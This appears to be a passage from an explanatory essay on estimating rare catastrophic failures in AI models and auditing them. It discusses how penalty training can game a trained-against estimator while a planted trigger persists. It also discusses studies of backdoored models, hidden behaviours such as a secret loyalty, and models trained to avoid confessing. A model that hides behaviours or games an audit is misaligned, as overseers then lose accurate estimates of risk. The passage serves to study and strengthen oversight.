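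The people running the audit shouldn't know the code words. They estimate the failure rate before and after the developer applies penalty training with the other estimator. If the model still deletes files on 900 of the 1,000 prompts but the audit estimate has fallen to 10⁻¹², training has made the audit estimate unreliable. If the deletions stop, the developer should also try variants of the trigger, because training may have changed it instead of removing it.

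No published study appears to have run this whole test on a rare-failure estimator. Schwarzer and Niekum came close with a simple game in which a program crosses a grid while avoiding traps. They made about 1.5 in every 1,000 grids dense with traps, so the sample used for the forecast usually contained none of them, and they could calculate the program's true risk on every grid. Training the program to make the forecast more accurate cut the squared error for the worst grid about 14-fold, and training it to play more safely cut the error about 15-fold. They didn't train the program to lower the forecast, so the experiment didn't test for gaming.

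There is more evidence on whether auditors can find planted behaviour that isn't especially rare. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text.

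Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found it in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents describing the behaviour, even after training that penalised confessions. But penalising confessions largely removed the tool's advantage when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations. A developer who plants failures in only one way could therefore misjudge how well the auditor works.

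An auditor also has to give the right answer when nothing is wrong. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An AI auditor that saw a sample of its outputs reported a hidden policy in all ten runs, but it also did so in nine of ten runs on a normal model. Asking the auditor for the trigger worked much better, as it identified the trigger in nine of ten runs on the altered model and never named it for the normal one.

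False alarms can also appear when the training method changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test for planted triggers in a model's weights. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the measurements, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 models with planted triggers. Penalty training also changes the training method, so a developer should measure false alarms on clean models trained with the same penalty.

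These tests need more models than most studies use. If an auditor raises no false alarms on six clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. If it finds all ten planted failures, it could still miss about a quarter of similar ones. To show that it catches at least 90%, it would have to find 29 in a row.

Even then, natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that fine-tuning leaves its behavioural changes in a concentrated form in a model's weights. A failure that developed over a long training run may be more spread out. But *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that did well on planted behaviours and also found notable behaviours in a real audit of Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

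### When the two estimates disagree

Suppose penalty training lowers the trained-against estimate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹¹, while the held-out estimate falls only from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. If both estimators use the same C and D, they measure the same quantity, the rate at which C fires on D. Writing P̂₁ and e₁ for the trained-against estimate and its error factor, and P̂₂ and e₂ for the held-out ones,

P̂₁ × e₁ = P̂₂ × e₂.

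P̂₁ has fallen 10,000-fold and P̂₂ twofold, so e₁ must have grown 5,000 times as much as e₂, whatever the real failure rate is. Training rewarded any growth in e₁, so gaming is the obvious cause to suspect.

The error could still be in the held-out estimator. It may have had an unlucky sample, or it may be unable to return values much below 10⁻⁸. Running it again on fresh samples tests the first explanation, and running it on a planted failure with a lower rate tests the second. Current estimators are inaccurate enough that a difference of one order of magnitude may only be noise, but a difference of nearly four should be explained before release.

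If both estimates fall 10,000-fold, the equation shows only that e₁ and e₂ have changed by the same factor. They may be unchanged, or both may have grown 10,000-fold because the estimators share a false assumption. Agreement also can't reveal errors in a C or D that both estimators share.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that penalty training removed the failure and a 50% chance that it only gamed the first estimator. The held-out estimate falls sharply 90% of the time in the first case and 40% of the time in the second, because the two estimators share some weaknesses. If both estimates fall sharply, the chance that the failure is gone rises from 50% to 69%. If only the first falls sharply, the chance drops to 14%. If the estimators shared more weaknesses, so that the 40% were 80%, a sharp fall in both would raise the chance only to 53%.

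When two estimators agree, their own quality checks add little evidence that they are right. Importance sampling estimates often come with an effective sample size, which drops when a few heavily weighted samples dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that this figure can stay high while the sampler misses whole kinds of failure, since failures it never samples have no effect on the weights. Two samplers that miss the same failures could therefore produce similar estimates, both with high effective sample sizes.

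### The records behind the estimate

Whether an audit estimate is good evidence depends on how the developer arrived at it, so a reader needs at least these records.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every estimator and detector that influenced training | An auditor on this list is no longer held out |
| Every audit query and the answer it returned | Repeated or detailed answers let the developer adapt to the auditor |
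| Every candidate model, including those discarded | The lowest of many estimates is usually too low |
| Who ran the audit, and with what access | A developer auditing its own model can choose which results to report |
| The exact model, C and D that the audit used | A later change to any of them can make the estimate out of date |

The first record should come from training logs as well as the developer's plan. Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward function, and a plan wouldn't have included that mistake. The records should also list which safeguards were active. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through its public interface, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts from their starting distribution. Their estimate therefore applies to the model with its filter, and could be wrong for a customer or an internal team that uses the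 model without the filter.

A safety case is a natural place for these records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given deployment context. For a rare-failure estimate, that context includes the expected inputs and the number of queries a day.

Company policies differ in how firmly they commit developers to outside checks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that three policies expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. This doesn't guarantee that an outsider will see the audit history. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. Candidate models that OpenAI rejected before any deployment may fall outside that assessment, so an evaluator should ask for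 them separately.

### What the developer can claim

Suppose a developer trains one model against activation extrapolation and audits it once with importance sampling, which gives an estimate of 10⁻¹³. The other checks also go well. The evidence could support this conclusion:

> C flagged none of 3 million independent outputs on inputs from D, so with 95% confidence it would flag fewer than one in a million. A held-out estimator, used once on the only candidate model, gave a rate of about 10⁻¹³ for such flags. In models trained with the same penalty, that estimator was accurate to within a factor of ten on all 30 failures planted at rates near 10⁻⁹. Nobody has tested it at lower rates. These figures do not cover catastrophes that C misses or inputs that D leaves out.

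This conclusion overstates the same evidence:

> Two independent methods confirm that the model will cause a catastrophe less than once every 27 years, even at a billion queries a day.

At that volume, direct sampling alone can establish only that there would be no more than 1,000 flagged outputs a day. The 27-year figure depends on an estimate 10,000 times lower than any rate at which the developer tested the auditor, and it assumes that C and D are perfect. One of the two methods was also used to train the model, so its agreement with the other is not independent confirmation.
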